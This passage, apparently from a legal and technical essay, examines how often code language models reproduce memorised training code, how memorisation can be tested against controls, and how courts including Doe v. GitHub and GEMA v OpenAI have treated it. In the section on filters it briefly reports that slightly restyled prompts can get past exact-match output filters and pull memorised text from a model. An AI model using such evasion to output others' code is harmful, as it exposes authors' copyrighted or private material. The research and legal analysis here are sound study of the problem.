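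Larger models usually memorise more. With 250 tokens of prompt, the smallest StarCoder2 model completed 48.3% of the original Java passages and the largest completed 54.9%. Salerno and colleagues conclude that in fine-tuning, small models memorise more of the new data than large ones, but their figures support this only for passages that appeared more than three times. For passages that appeared one to three times, the largest model gained more than the smallest.

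Longer prompts also draw out more memorised code. The largest StarCoder2 model completed 45.5% of the original passages when given 100 tokens and 54.9% when given 250. Repeated attempts make a memorised passage more likely to appear, which is why Colombo and colleagues' figures depend so much on whether they use the worst of five answers or the average.

Fine-tuning can also make code that a model memorised earlier harder to extract. After StarCoder2 was trained on the new Java files, its rate of reproducing the original passages fell from 54.9% to 23.5%. A test on a base model may therefore overstate how much memorised code the finished product will output.

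### Is verbatim copying an overrated risk?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, think researchers pay far too much attention to verbatim regurgitation. Their main concern is privacy, but they also say word-for-word memorisation from a model's main training poses no significant copyright risk, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Developers train on huge, varied datasets only a few times over, so models retain little of most passages. Mireshghallah and Li consider fine-tuning a real risk, because it uses less data and repeats it more.

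The high rates above don't contradict this. From the original training data, Salerno and colleagues tested only passages with more than three duplicates, which Mireshghallah and Li's reassurance doesn't cover. But the argument fits code poorly, because so much code is duplicated, as the DéjàVu study found. The author of a popular library has more to worry about than an obscure programmer, who probably has little.

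Exact matching also undercounts memorised text because it misses copies with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured this for prose, not code, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data and compared its output with the next 50 tokens of the article. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 0.61% of these passages exactly. Allowing up to five single-token additions, removals or replacements raised this to 1.62%.

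Greedy decoding gives only one answer, though, so the researchers also estimated the total probability of every answer within five edits of the original. At each step they kept the 20 most probable partial answers and extended them, then added up the probabilities of the final answers that were close enough. They counted a passage as extractable if the total was at least one in a thousand. On this measure the rate was at least 2.57%, more than four times the first figure. The rates for Wikipedia articles written after the model's training were close to zero, so the higher rate wasn't simply due to chance matches.

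The extra cases come from near-exact copies. For example, given one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of reproducing the text that follows exactly, but at least a 72% chance of reproducing it with five or fewer edits. In a larger Llama model, typical edits were small, such as a space after a dash.

A tolerance of five edits may be too strict for code. If a model renames a variable that appears six times in the 50 tokens, the change counts as six edits, whereas JPlag would ignore the new name.

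Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for code in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They tested four open models, including OLMo 3 32B, on functions of 10 to 50 lines with some meaningful logic. They prompted each model with up to 250 tokens, ending with the function's first line, and counted an output as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. They then excluded any function that a comparison model without the same training could also reproduce, which left between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions.

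They also looked for functions that a model had rewritten in different words. A coding agent ran the original and the model's version on about ten sets of inputs, and the two counted as equivalent if they behaved the same at least 80% of the time. For OLMo 3 32B, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions passed this test, differed in wording from the original, and again had no equivalent from the comparison model. Text matching missed 92% of the functions the agent flagged. That is alarming for a company with secret trading rules in its code, but it matters less for copyright, which doesn't protect what a function does.

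Much stronger models still memorise code. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real projects, after finding that frontier models could reproduce the official solutions exactly or almost exactly. This doesn't measure how often models reproduce ordinary code, and people have probably discussed those tasks online more than most code.

### Filters and source links in coding assistants

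Copilot has an optional filter for code that matches public repositories. It checks about 150 characters of a suggestion and its surrounding code against an index of public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match. In `is_newer`, 150 characters is about five lines. The index isn't the same as the training data, so the filter can miss code from outside GitHub or from repositories that GitHub hasn't indexed.

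Small changes can also defeat this kind of filter. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocked every exact match with the training data, and found that slightly restyled prompts still produced memorised text with small differences. The same year, the programmer Tim Davis complained that Copilot "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code" even when set to block public code.

Users who would rather see the matches can turn on code referencing, which shows where the matching code appears on GitHub and what licence it has. Amazon's coding assistant has a similar feature. Referencing suits open-source code better than a filter does, because users can keep the code and follow its licence.

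*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension for Copilot that searches the whole web. The extension uses a language model with a search tool to find pages related to the generated code, extracts the code from those pages, and keeps the links where the code is similar enough. It then looks for a licence in the repository or, failing that, on the page. For example, it assumes that code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow has that site's standard licence.

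The researchers tested the tool on 201 programming tasks in Java and Python. Its search returned 541 links, of which they considered only 43 highly relevant, for 37 of the 201 pieces of code. They then filtered the links by similarity. With a clone detector and a threshold of 0.8, all the remaining links were relevant. With a measure of shared words and a threshold of 0.5, only 58% were relevant on one of the two sets of tasks. The researchers couldn't say how many sources the tool had missed, because nobody knows the true source of most generated code.

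When the tool found a licence, it was usually the right one. It found licences for 240 of the 541 links, and 17 of those were wrong, often because it had picked up the licence for the web page instead of the code.

Even a perfect match doesn't show which code came first. The page might contain the code that the model learned from, another copy of it, or code that a different user recently generated. Bifolco and colleagues hope that a future version will detect whether the code on the page was written by AI.

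## How can memorised code be told from code the model would have written anyway?

Language models can reproduce a passage word for word even when the training data contains no exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, removed passages it could complete from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete some of them. An exact match with someone's code therefore does not prove that the model trained on that exact code. How much this helps a defendant depends on why the match occurred.

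### Deleting a passage and training again

Their main model had 1.6 billion weights and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The researchers took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them, and found 151,598 passages where it produced the other 25 exactly. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed 40% of the deleted passages.

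The researchers then tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of text that had a shorter run of tokens in common with a listed passage:

| Run of shared tokens that triggers deletion | Training data deleted | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (an exact copy) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 31% | 1.1% |

The steep fall suggests that the model had learned many of the passages from near-copies. To check, Liu and colleagues picked a few surviving passages at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies of every one. One passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with different punctuation or a few words missing. Another came from a website that sells essays, whose pages differ only in the essay's title. The strictest filter left mostly text that anyone could continue,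 such as the alphabet or the ten times table.

The researchers found no case where a model had composed a distinctive passage independently. But their largest model had only 2.8 billion weights, so a much stronger model might do it.

This makes the 40% much less useful to a defendant. A model that learned a function from a fork with one renamed variable still copied the function. The experiment works better as a rebuttal to a developer who searches its training data for the exact text, finds nothing, and concludes that the model can't have copied it.

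Near-copies are common in code. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, and notes that many of the passages the model had memorised were licence headers, including one that starts with a copyright notice for 2013. Deleting that header would leave copies that differ only in the year.

Someone can also deliberately hide a text from an exact search. Liu and colleagues took a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, made many versions of it with about half the tokens replaced at random, and fine-tuned several models on them. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to write the original exactly. A developer who says that a work isn't in its training data should therefore explain how it searched.

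### The matched comparison

Someone who finds a match between a model's output and its training data has the same problem as the expert in *Selle v. Gibb*, who had no other songs for comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, address it with a test that has four steps:

1. Choose the candidates, the passages that the model may have memorised.
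2. Choose controls, which are similar passages known to be outside the training data. They should come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to a passage when prompted with the text before it.
4. Decide how often a false claim would be acceptable, use the controls to set a threshold for that rate, and claim memorisation only for candidates that score above it.

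A passage with near-copies in the training data isn't a valid control. Cooper and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues for treating such passages as unseen. The criticism is fair for the Sixth Amendment passage, although Liu and colleagues had found and reported its near-copies themselves.

With $N$ controls, the p-value of a candidate is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N + 1}$$

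If none of 99 controls scores as high as the candidate, $p$ is 1/100. If two do, it is 3/100, because the numerator also counts the candidate itself. If the candidate were another unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first by luck one time in 100.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With 99 controls, $p$ cannot be lower than 1/100, however high the candidate scores. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. With 5,000 controls, the candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control to meet that rate.

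The comparison also identifies prompts whose output isn't evidence of memorisation. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to repeat a passage from the prompt, it repeated 70.1% of training passages exactly and 70.6% of unseen ones. They had a similar result with a method that searches for a strange-looking prompt to draw out a chosen sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version, they found prompts that made Llama 2 13B likely to produce both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. A plaintiff who tries thousands of prompts to get their own code out of a model should put the same effort into code that the model can't have seen.

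### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and had it generate what came next, always choosing the most probable token.

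When the ending was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 377 of the training passages (7.54%) and 91 of the controls. The scoring is all-or-nothing, so a reproduced candidate ties with those 91 controls and its p-value is (1 + 91)/5,001, or 1.84%. This is the test's false-positive floor. Predictable text would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent memorisation (1.84% out of 7.54%), but the test can't identify which passages those are.

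Ten tokens is about one line of code. Gabel and Su's measurements suggested that a one-line match is poor evidence that a person copied the code, and these figures suggest the same for models.

With 50-token endings, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but it also reproduced just one control, a baseline of 0.04%. Even that control contained text from before the training cutoff. An exact 50-token match is rare, but it is far better evidence of memorisation than a 10-token match.

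The probability the model gives each ending is a finer measure. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token ending counted as memorised only if its probability was above 0.95, because some unseen endings also had probabilities close to 1. For a 50-token ending, a probability of about one in 112,000 was enough. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers estimated that 2.64% of the 50-token endings were memorised, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token endings.

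Controls also help when comparing models, because a larger model is usually better at predicting text it has never seen. In a version of the experiment with cleaner controls, the model with 7 billion weights had memorised an estimated 2.74% of 50-token endings, compared with 3.68% for the 13-billion model and 3.70% for the 32-billion model. The two larger models memorised more than the smallest, but at this strict false-positive rate they did not clearly differ from each other.

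A model can memorise a passage that it will almost never output. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, using a novel that Brown published after the model's training as the control. They found that 68.5% of the older book was in passages that scored above anything original in the newer one. The threshold was a probability of only $10^{-21}$. If a passage has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

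$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At $p = 10^{-21}$, a passage would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing word for word. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of the book was in passages with a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. The other 56% could matter to a claim that the weights themselves are a copy of the book, but it would hardly matter to a claim about what users see.

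### What a passing or failing score means

Failing the test is no evidence that a passage was not memorised. A different prompt might have made the model produce it, or the controls might have been so predictable that a memorised passage couldn't stand out from them. For example, a model that had memorised a routine function like `is_newer` word for word might give similar probabilities to other routine functions, and the test would then support no conclusion about `is_newer`.

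Contaminated controls can also hide memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest threshold, removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. A developer therefore can't present a failure to detect memorisation as proof of independent creation.

Passing the test is evidence of memorisation, but it is easy to overstate because the false-positive rate applies to each passage separately. A programmer who tests 1,000 functions at a rate of 1% should expect about ten false positives even if the model memorised none of them.

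A p-value of 1% does not mean that the chance of memorisation is 99%. Suppose that a model memorised 20 of the 1,000 functions and that the test detects ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would also wrongly flag about ten of the other 980. Any one claim is then about as likely to be wrong as right, which would not meet the usual standard of proof in a civil case. If the programmer used a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the test still detected ten memorised functions, only about one claim would be false.

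### Training with and without the code

Another approach is to ask what the model would have written if it had never seen the code. A model has *counterfactually memorised* a function if it reproduces the function but an otherwise identical model trained without that function does not. This is close to the legal question because it tests whether the model had to see the function to reproduce it.

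The ideal experiment would retrain a large model for every disputed function, which would be far too expensive. Meeus and colleagues instead used copies of models saved partway through training. OLMo 3, for example, had a long main stage of training and then a shorter stage on selected data, including code. They used the copy saved before the shorter stage as the reference model and the copy saved after it as the exposed model.

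In one set of 5,000 Python functions, the exposed version of OLMo 3 32B reproduced about 80 (1.6%) near-verbatim, and the reference model reproduced about 60 (1.2%). Only about 25 (0.5%) came from the exposed model alone. This is slightly more than the difference between the two totals because the reference model also reproduced a few functions that the exposed model didn't. Without the reference model, someone might have attributed all 80 to the later training instead of about 25.

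The reference model reproduced even more in other programming languages, up to 4.3% of functions in Rust. These functions were at least ten lines long, so a long match doesn't always show that the model learned the function from a particular dataset.

The reference model is an imperfect control and can err in either direction. It may already have been trained on the code, because some of the code from the later stage also appeared in the main stage, and the Python set consisted of rewritten code that may have overlapped with earlier training data. If both models memorised a function, the comparison counts it as code the model would have written anyway. The 55 or so Python functions that both models reproduced may therefore include memorised code.

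The exposed model had trained on much more than the functions in the test. That extra training may have made it better at programming, so it might write a function that the reference model couldn't, even if it hadn't memorised that function. Meeus and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving out the description of what each function should do and choosing functions with specific logic. These choices make skill a less likely explanation but don't exclude it.

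Classification is also somewhat arbitrary near the BLEU cutoff of 0.75. If the exposed model scored 0.76 and the reference model 0.74, the function would count as counterfactually memorised, although the two outputs were about equally close to the original.

### Same behaviour, different wording

Meeus and colleagues made the same comparison for functions that a model reproduced in behaviour but not in wording. Across all four models, the exposed version alone reproduced 0.3% to 3.4% of functions this way. The rates were lowest for two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, at 0.3% to 0.5%.

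These rates don't describe ordinary code. Meeus and colleagues had a language model pick out functions whose logic an owner might want to keep confidential, such as a company's pricing rules. Only 7% to 10% of the functions they sampled qualified.

In the main example, a function from the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. The exposed model's prompt included only the function's first line and some of the code before it, but the model wrote a function with the same logic in a different structure. The two functions gave the same result for 80% of the test inputs. The reference model's function never gave the same result as the original.

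Such a match may be good evidence of factual copying if the values are arbitrary, like the fictitious listings in *Feist*. But the owner of the city function could still lose, as Rural did, because copyright doesn't protect the function's behaviour and the values may be facts. The owner would have to show that the new version also took protected expression, such as an original selection of values or a detailed structure that the task didn't require.

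Code can also match the original's text without behaving the same way. About 67% of the functions that text matching flagged were not functionally equivalent to the original, and some shared only boilerplate or comments with it. But a version that copied most of a function's distinctive text and introduced a bug could still infringe, even though it would fail a test of behaviour.

Copied behaviour can be especially hard to trace to one author. Python functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 counterparts in the later training data that were similar in meaning but not in text. For functions that it reproduced in neither way, the average was about 14. The model may have learned the logic from dozens of versions by different people, and logic that so many people have written is less likely to be distinctive.

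### Choosing controls for code

Cooper and colleagues tested prose, so using their method on code requires deciding what counts as a similar passage. A fair control for `is_newer` would be another short, routine Python function with a similar amount of code before it. If the controls were difficult scientific algorithms, the model would give them low probabilities, and `is_newer` could look memorised just because it is easy.

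Files written after the training cutoff are the obvious source of controls, because there are many of them and nobody has to write them specially. But so many files on GitHub are duplicates that a file's date is poor evidence that its contents are new. Someone would have to search older code for near-copies of each file before using it as a control. Any copies they missed would tend to raise the threshold, which favours the developer.

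Newer code can also differ from older code in ways that favour the plaintiff. If the controls use a library that came out after the model's training, the model will predict them badly. The threshold will then be too low, and ordinary older code may look memorised. Restricting the controls to libraries and language features that existed before the training would help.

A model may also predict another model's code unusually well, since both tend to make conventional choices. If models wrote much of the new code, that code could set a threshold that few human-written functions would reach, even if the model had memorised them.

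For the books, Cooper and colleagues chose controls by the same author. The equivalent for code would be newer functions from the same repository, which would probably have similar naming and formatting. But programmers often write a new function by adapting an old one, so anyone using these controls would need to search especially carefully for near-copies.

New solutions to the same task would be closer to the legal idea of independent creation. Programmers who had never seen `is_newer` could write their own versions from a description, as the engineer in *NEC v. Intel* wrote his own microcode. Researchers could then check whether the model gives the original a much higher probability than the new versions. If it does, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason, because every version does the same job.

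This would take a lot of work, because getting a p-value of 1/100 requires 99 independent versions, and even 1/20 requires 19. The programmers couldn't use a coding assistant that might have memorised the original. The versions would also differ in length, and a shorter version tends to get a higher total probability because it has fewer token probabilities to multiply. Comparing the average probability per token would reduce this problem but not remove it, since some versions would contain more routine code than others.

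The original might also be the most conventional version, in which case a model that had never seen it could still give it a higher probability than all the others. Comparing the probabilities of different parts of the function would help, because a high probability for the useless line `spare = 17` would be much stronger evidence of memorisation than a high probability for the code that splits at the dots.

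Someone could test that line separately by replacing 17 with 99 other numbers and checking whether the model gives the original a higher probability than any of them. If the programmer could equally well have chosen any of the 100 numbers, this would happen by chance 1 time in 100. But people may choose 17 more often than most numbers when they want an arbitrary one, and a model could have learned that pattern from other code. The same test on unrelated functions would show whether the model also ranks 17 first there.

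## What have courts decided about models that reproduce training material?

In *Doe v. GitHub*, the best-known US case about a model reproducing other people's code, programmers tested Copilot by typing in parts of their own files and reading what it wrote next. No court has decided in the case whether Copilot copied anything, because the programmers never sued for copyright infringement.

### A claim about missing notices

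Five programmers, suing as Does 1 to 5, filed a case against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in November 2022, seeking to represent other programmers whose code was on GitHub. The first complaint made a dozen claims, including breach of contract, unfair competition and invasion of privacy, according to GitHub and Microsoft's *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025). Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

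The claim that went to appeal was about copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author names, notices and licence terms attached to copies of a work. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to intentionally remove or alter CMI, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it, if they know or have reason to know that this will help or conceal an infringement. The programmers alleged that Copilot reproduced their code without its notices. They valued this claim at more than $9 billion in damages, but later dropped that demand and asked only for a court order to stop the alleged violations.

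### The 1% figure

The programmers' *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025) quotes GitHub's published statement that about 1% of the time, a suggestion may contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matches the training data. Tigar thought this was enough to show a substantial risk that Copilot would output the programmers' code, so they could ask for a court order. They couldn't yet claim damages, because they had no example of Copilot outputting their code.

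The 1% isn't a rate of copying, because a match of that length can be only about five lines long, and Copilot would probably have written some of the matching code anyway. Albert Ziegler's stricter search found a much lower rate, about 0.009% of suggestions.

Neither figure measures the risk to a particular programmer. GitHub and Microsoft argued that matches tend to involve well-known code, and that the programmers had not alleged that their code was well known or had spread beyond their own repositories. Models are more likely to memorise material that is duplicated in their training data, which supports this argument.

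But a small chance per suggestion can add up over millions of suggestions. Suppose Copilot makes 10 million suggestions a day, 1% of them match training code, and one match in a million comes from a particular repository. That repository's code would then appear about once every ten days. These numbers are invented, and one match in a million could be far too high for an obscure project.

### Twenty-two lines in, eighteen lines out

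To claim damages, the programmers needed examples from their own code, so they tried to make Copilot produce some. They got results for three of the five programmers. Doe 1's file contained 54 lines of what GitHub and Microsoft call repetitive instructions. The programmers entered 22 of those lines verbatim, and Copilot wrote 18 more. The programmers described these 18 lines as a "modified format" of the next 32 lines in the file and acknowledged that the match was not exact.

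Doe 5's result was closer. The code included tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. A 2024 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the allegation that someone who typed the first test and the name of the second would be offered "a verbatim copy" of the rest of the second.

Both results are weaker evidence than they look. Programmers often write a series of tests from one template, changing only a name and a value or two. A model given one complete test and the name of the next might write the second correctly without having been trained on the file. Doe 1's prompt may have given Copilot a pattern to continue in the same way. An odd error message in the output that was not in the prompt would have been much better evidence, but the public versions of these documents black out the code, so outsiders can't check for one.

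The complaint also alleged that Copilot sometimes adds lines that even an amateur would recognise as irrelevant, because they often accompanied the relevant code in the training data. Such lines are more promising as evidence of copying, since the useless instructions in Uniden's radio software were good evidence that it came from Johnson's. But if the extra lines appeared often in the training data, many projects probably contained them, so they would not identify a single author.

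### From identical copies to new works

In January 2024 Tigar dismissed the claim about missing notices because Copilot's versions were not identical to the originals. The programmers amended their complaint to add research on memorisation, and in June he dismissed the claim for good. He found no example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work. He also doubted that, in normal use, Copilot would reproduce anything verbatim beyond short, common functions.

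Doe 5's second test is not clearly such an example, because it was only part of a larger piece of code. The programmers' *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) notes that the defendants had argued that excerpts weren't enough.

Requiring identical copies would be a bad test for factual copying. If Copilot had reproduced all 54 lines of Doe 1's file but renamed one variable, the copying would be obvious even though the files would not be identical.

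But Tigar was applying the requirement to a different question, whether anyone had removed a notice from a copy. In a *Stanford Law Review* note, Bersh (2026) defends an exact-match rule for these claims against language models. The rule would limit liability to outputs that exactly match the training data, where the removal is clear and the developer could have avoided it.

The programmers based their appeal on the wording of the statute. Section 1202(b) does not mention identical copies, although other parts of the DMCA do, and the programmers argued that requiring them would let anyone escape liability by making one cosmetic change. By then the defendants had stopped defending a strict requirement. GitHub and Microsoft argued that a difference between two versions usually indicates that the defendant wrote something new and didn't strip the notice from an existing copy.

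On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the defendants. It held that the programmers had standing, meaning a real enough stake to bring the claim, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But they had described Copilot as a model that finds statistical patterns in code and uses them to predict the most likely continuation. The court concluded from this description that Copilot creates new works that never had any CMI, so it had nothing to remove.

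*US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes Judge Eric Miller's explanation that someone who makes a new work without copyright management information (CMI) "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything". In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Mullin argues that the programmers were trying to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

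On appeal, the programmers also argued that early versions of Copilot often reproduced notices along with the code and that the defendants then stopped this, perhaps by stripping the notices from the files before training. Stripping them would have removed CMI from existing copies. But the court held that the programmers had forfeited this theory. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not made it clear enough to the court that they wanted to pursue it. Another plaintiff could still raise it.

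### What the ruling leaves open

The phrase "new works" is not a finding of independent creation. Someone who writes out a poem from memory and leaves off the poet's name has copied the poem, but has not removed the name from an existing copy. Copilot could likewise reproduce a memorised function without removing a notice from anything. Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy told Vaughan-Nichols in an interview that the decision is easy to overread and that it accepts that generating code may be infringement.

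The ruling also leaves open some CMI claims about a model's output. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported the defendants, quotes the court's rule that a similar work's lack of CMI isn't enough "without facts showing its removal or alteration". CCIA adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A stronger claim might involve output that includes most of a licence header but names a different author.

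A long exact match alone may not be enough for a claim to succeed. The complaint alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code, and the claim still failed. On this point, Bersh's rule would have been more favorable to the programmers than the court's decision was.

If the programmers had sued for infringement, they could have asked the court to infer copying from access and similarity. Access should have been easy to show, since they alleged in their complaint that Copilot trained on every available public repository on GitHub. The parties would have argued over whether 18 modified lines from a repetitive file were similar enough, and then whether those lines contained any protected expression.

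Two contract claims remain, which Tigar put on hold during the appeal. Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative told Vaughan-Nichols that the claim about open-source licences is still before the district court. Those licences require attribution on copies and derivatives of the code, so the programmers will presumably have to show that Copilot's output is a copy or a derivative. There has been no news of a petition for the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

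### Nine songs in Munich

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that a model had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos". GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts.

Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, so the judges did not have to infer access. They compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, reasoning that texts of that length and complexity would not match by chance.

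OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The court held that a lyric fixed in a model's weights is a copy, even though a person can read it only by prompting the model. The German exception for text and data mining covers copies made to analyse text, and the court held that it doesn't extend to a copy that stays in the finished model.

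The judgment was not final. OpenAI said that it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

The Munich court's reasoning about chance seems right for lyrics, but it would be riskier to apply to code. A songwriter can follow one line with almost anything, but a programmer who has split two version numbers at the dots will probably compare the pieces next. A matching function can therefore be weaker evidence of copying than a matching verse of the same length. A court that applied this reasoning to code would need to know how often models write the same function without having seen it.

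If the developer had not accepted that it trained on the work, a match as close as those in Munich would also have to serve as evidence of access. Under Posner's argument in *Ty v. GMA*, it could do so if nothing else explained the match.

### What plaintiffs have to plead in the United States

US plaintiffs can get an infringement claim about a model's output past a motion to dismiss without a word-for-word match. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan let a group of authors continue with such a claim against OpenAI. One output at issue was ChatGPT's summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He held that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the book because of what it took from the plot, characters and setting.

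This would help a programmer less than a novelist. A novel's plot and characters can be protected expression, but a summary of a program mostly describes its function, which copyright doesn't protect. Filtration under *Altai* could also remove much of the program's structure, so a programmer whose only evidence is similar structure may have little left to compare.

In December 2025 Stein ruled on a motion to dismiss in the same group of cases. Barry Sookman (2025) reports that Stein confirmed plaintiffs can bring viable claims for infringing output and for intentional removal of CMI. The Ninth Circuit's decision came nine months later and does not bind courts in New York, so CMI claims may still have a better chance there. These rulings only decide whether a case can continue, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

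In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about whether training on books was fair use. The evidence showed that even prompts designed to extract training text could not make Meta's Llama models produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. A similar limit would protect code less, since 50 words can be most of a short function.

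### Whose words were in the prompt?

GitHub and Microsoft called the programmers' tests "a contrivance no real-world user would employ". Users don't normally type 22 lines of a stranger's file, and anyone who has those lines can probably get the rest from the same public repository. OpenAI similarly accused *The New York Times* of feeding ChatGPT parts of the newspaper's articles to get the rest back.

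The programmers replied that the Supreme Court allows people to run tests to expose continuing violations. Their *Appellants' Reply Brief* cites *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Court let a Black woman who had posed as a renter sue over false information about which flats were available. The comparison isn't perfect, because she asked what any renter would ask, whereas the programmers gave Copilot a prompt that few ordinary users would write.

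An artificial prompt can still show that a model has memorised something. The prompt that led ChatGPT to output part of Holly Black's biography was highly contrived, but the text could not have come from it. The problem with the programmers' tests is that the prompts may have contained most of the answer.

The same function can produce good or bad evidence of copying, depending on where the prompt stops. Suppose a tester prompts a model with `is_newer` up to the end of the first `while` loop, and the model writes the second. The second loop is the first with `a` and `b` swapped, so a model not trained on the function could easily write it. If the tester instead stops after the misspelled comment and the model's next line is `spare = 17`, nothing in the prompt explains that line, even though the prompt is word for word from the original.

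The programmers could have measured how much their prompts revealed about the code that followed. For Doe 5, they could have collected 100 similar test files written after Copilot's training, given Copilot the first test and the name of the second from each, and counted how often it completed the second test exactly. If it completed 40 exactly, the p-value for Doe 5's match would be about 41% (41/101), and the match would be almost no evidence of copying. If it completed none exactly, the p-value would be about 1% (1/101).

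Even a successful test would not show that ordinary users receive the code. If the claim is about output, the developer can argue that only the code's owner received it, after requesting it.

Developers also argue that users are responsible for what they ask a model to produce. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers want the court to rule that Anthropic infringed 499 song lyrics by training on them and through the output of its model, Claude. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic replies that users supply the "volitional conduct" behind any lyrics in the output, meaning the act that directly causes a copy. US courts generally hold only the person who performs that act directly liable.

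The Munich court rejected a similar argument from OpenAI and held the company responsible, because it had chosen the training data and the prompts were simple. A programmer who asks for a function to compare version numbers is harder to blame for a memorised copy than a user who asks for the words of a song by name, because the programmer hasn't chosen a particular work.

In *Concord*, Anthropic cited the *Doe v. GitHub* ruling the day after it came out to argue against the publishers' copyright management information (CMI) claim. Judge Eumi Lee had not decided either side's motion at that point, and according to PayAuthors, the hearing was set for 21 October 2026.

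## Does the inference hold when the training data is unknown?

In the Munich case, both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. A programmer who finds a familiar function in someone else's product often won't know whether the model that generated it was trained on their repository, and the product's owner may not know either. A court has to decide whose access to look for before it can weigh the match.

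### The user's access and the model's

Chiba-Okabe points out that access can mean access by the person who used the model or by the model itself. Suppose a user who has never seen the repository asks for a function to compare version numbers and gets `is_newer`, including the misspelled comment. If only the user's access counted, there would be no copying, and anyone could avoid liability by having a model supply the code. If the model's access counts, the user may infringe the copyright in a program they have never heard of.

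Factual copying depends on where the later work came from, so the model's access should be enough. The function went from the repository into the weights and then to the user, and its source is the same whether or not the user knows it. Who should be liable for the copying is a separate question.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has tried to answer both. In March 2024 a subcommittee of its advisory council published guidance called the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright", after receiving almost 25,000 public comments. The law professor Ueno, in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, describes the result as a statement of the subcommittee's provisional views. He was a member. The guidance applies the Japanese requirement of reliance to three situations:

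| Did the user know the work? | Was it in the training data? | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | Yes, if the user had the model generate the work's expression |
| No | Yes | Usually presumed |
| No | No | No, the match is a coincidence |

A user who pastes in the work or types its title is in the first row. The user who received `is_newer` is in the second, and may infringe without knowing about the repository. If this user was not careless, the owner can get a court order to stop the use and perhaps the equivalent of a licence fee, but no damages.

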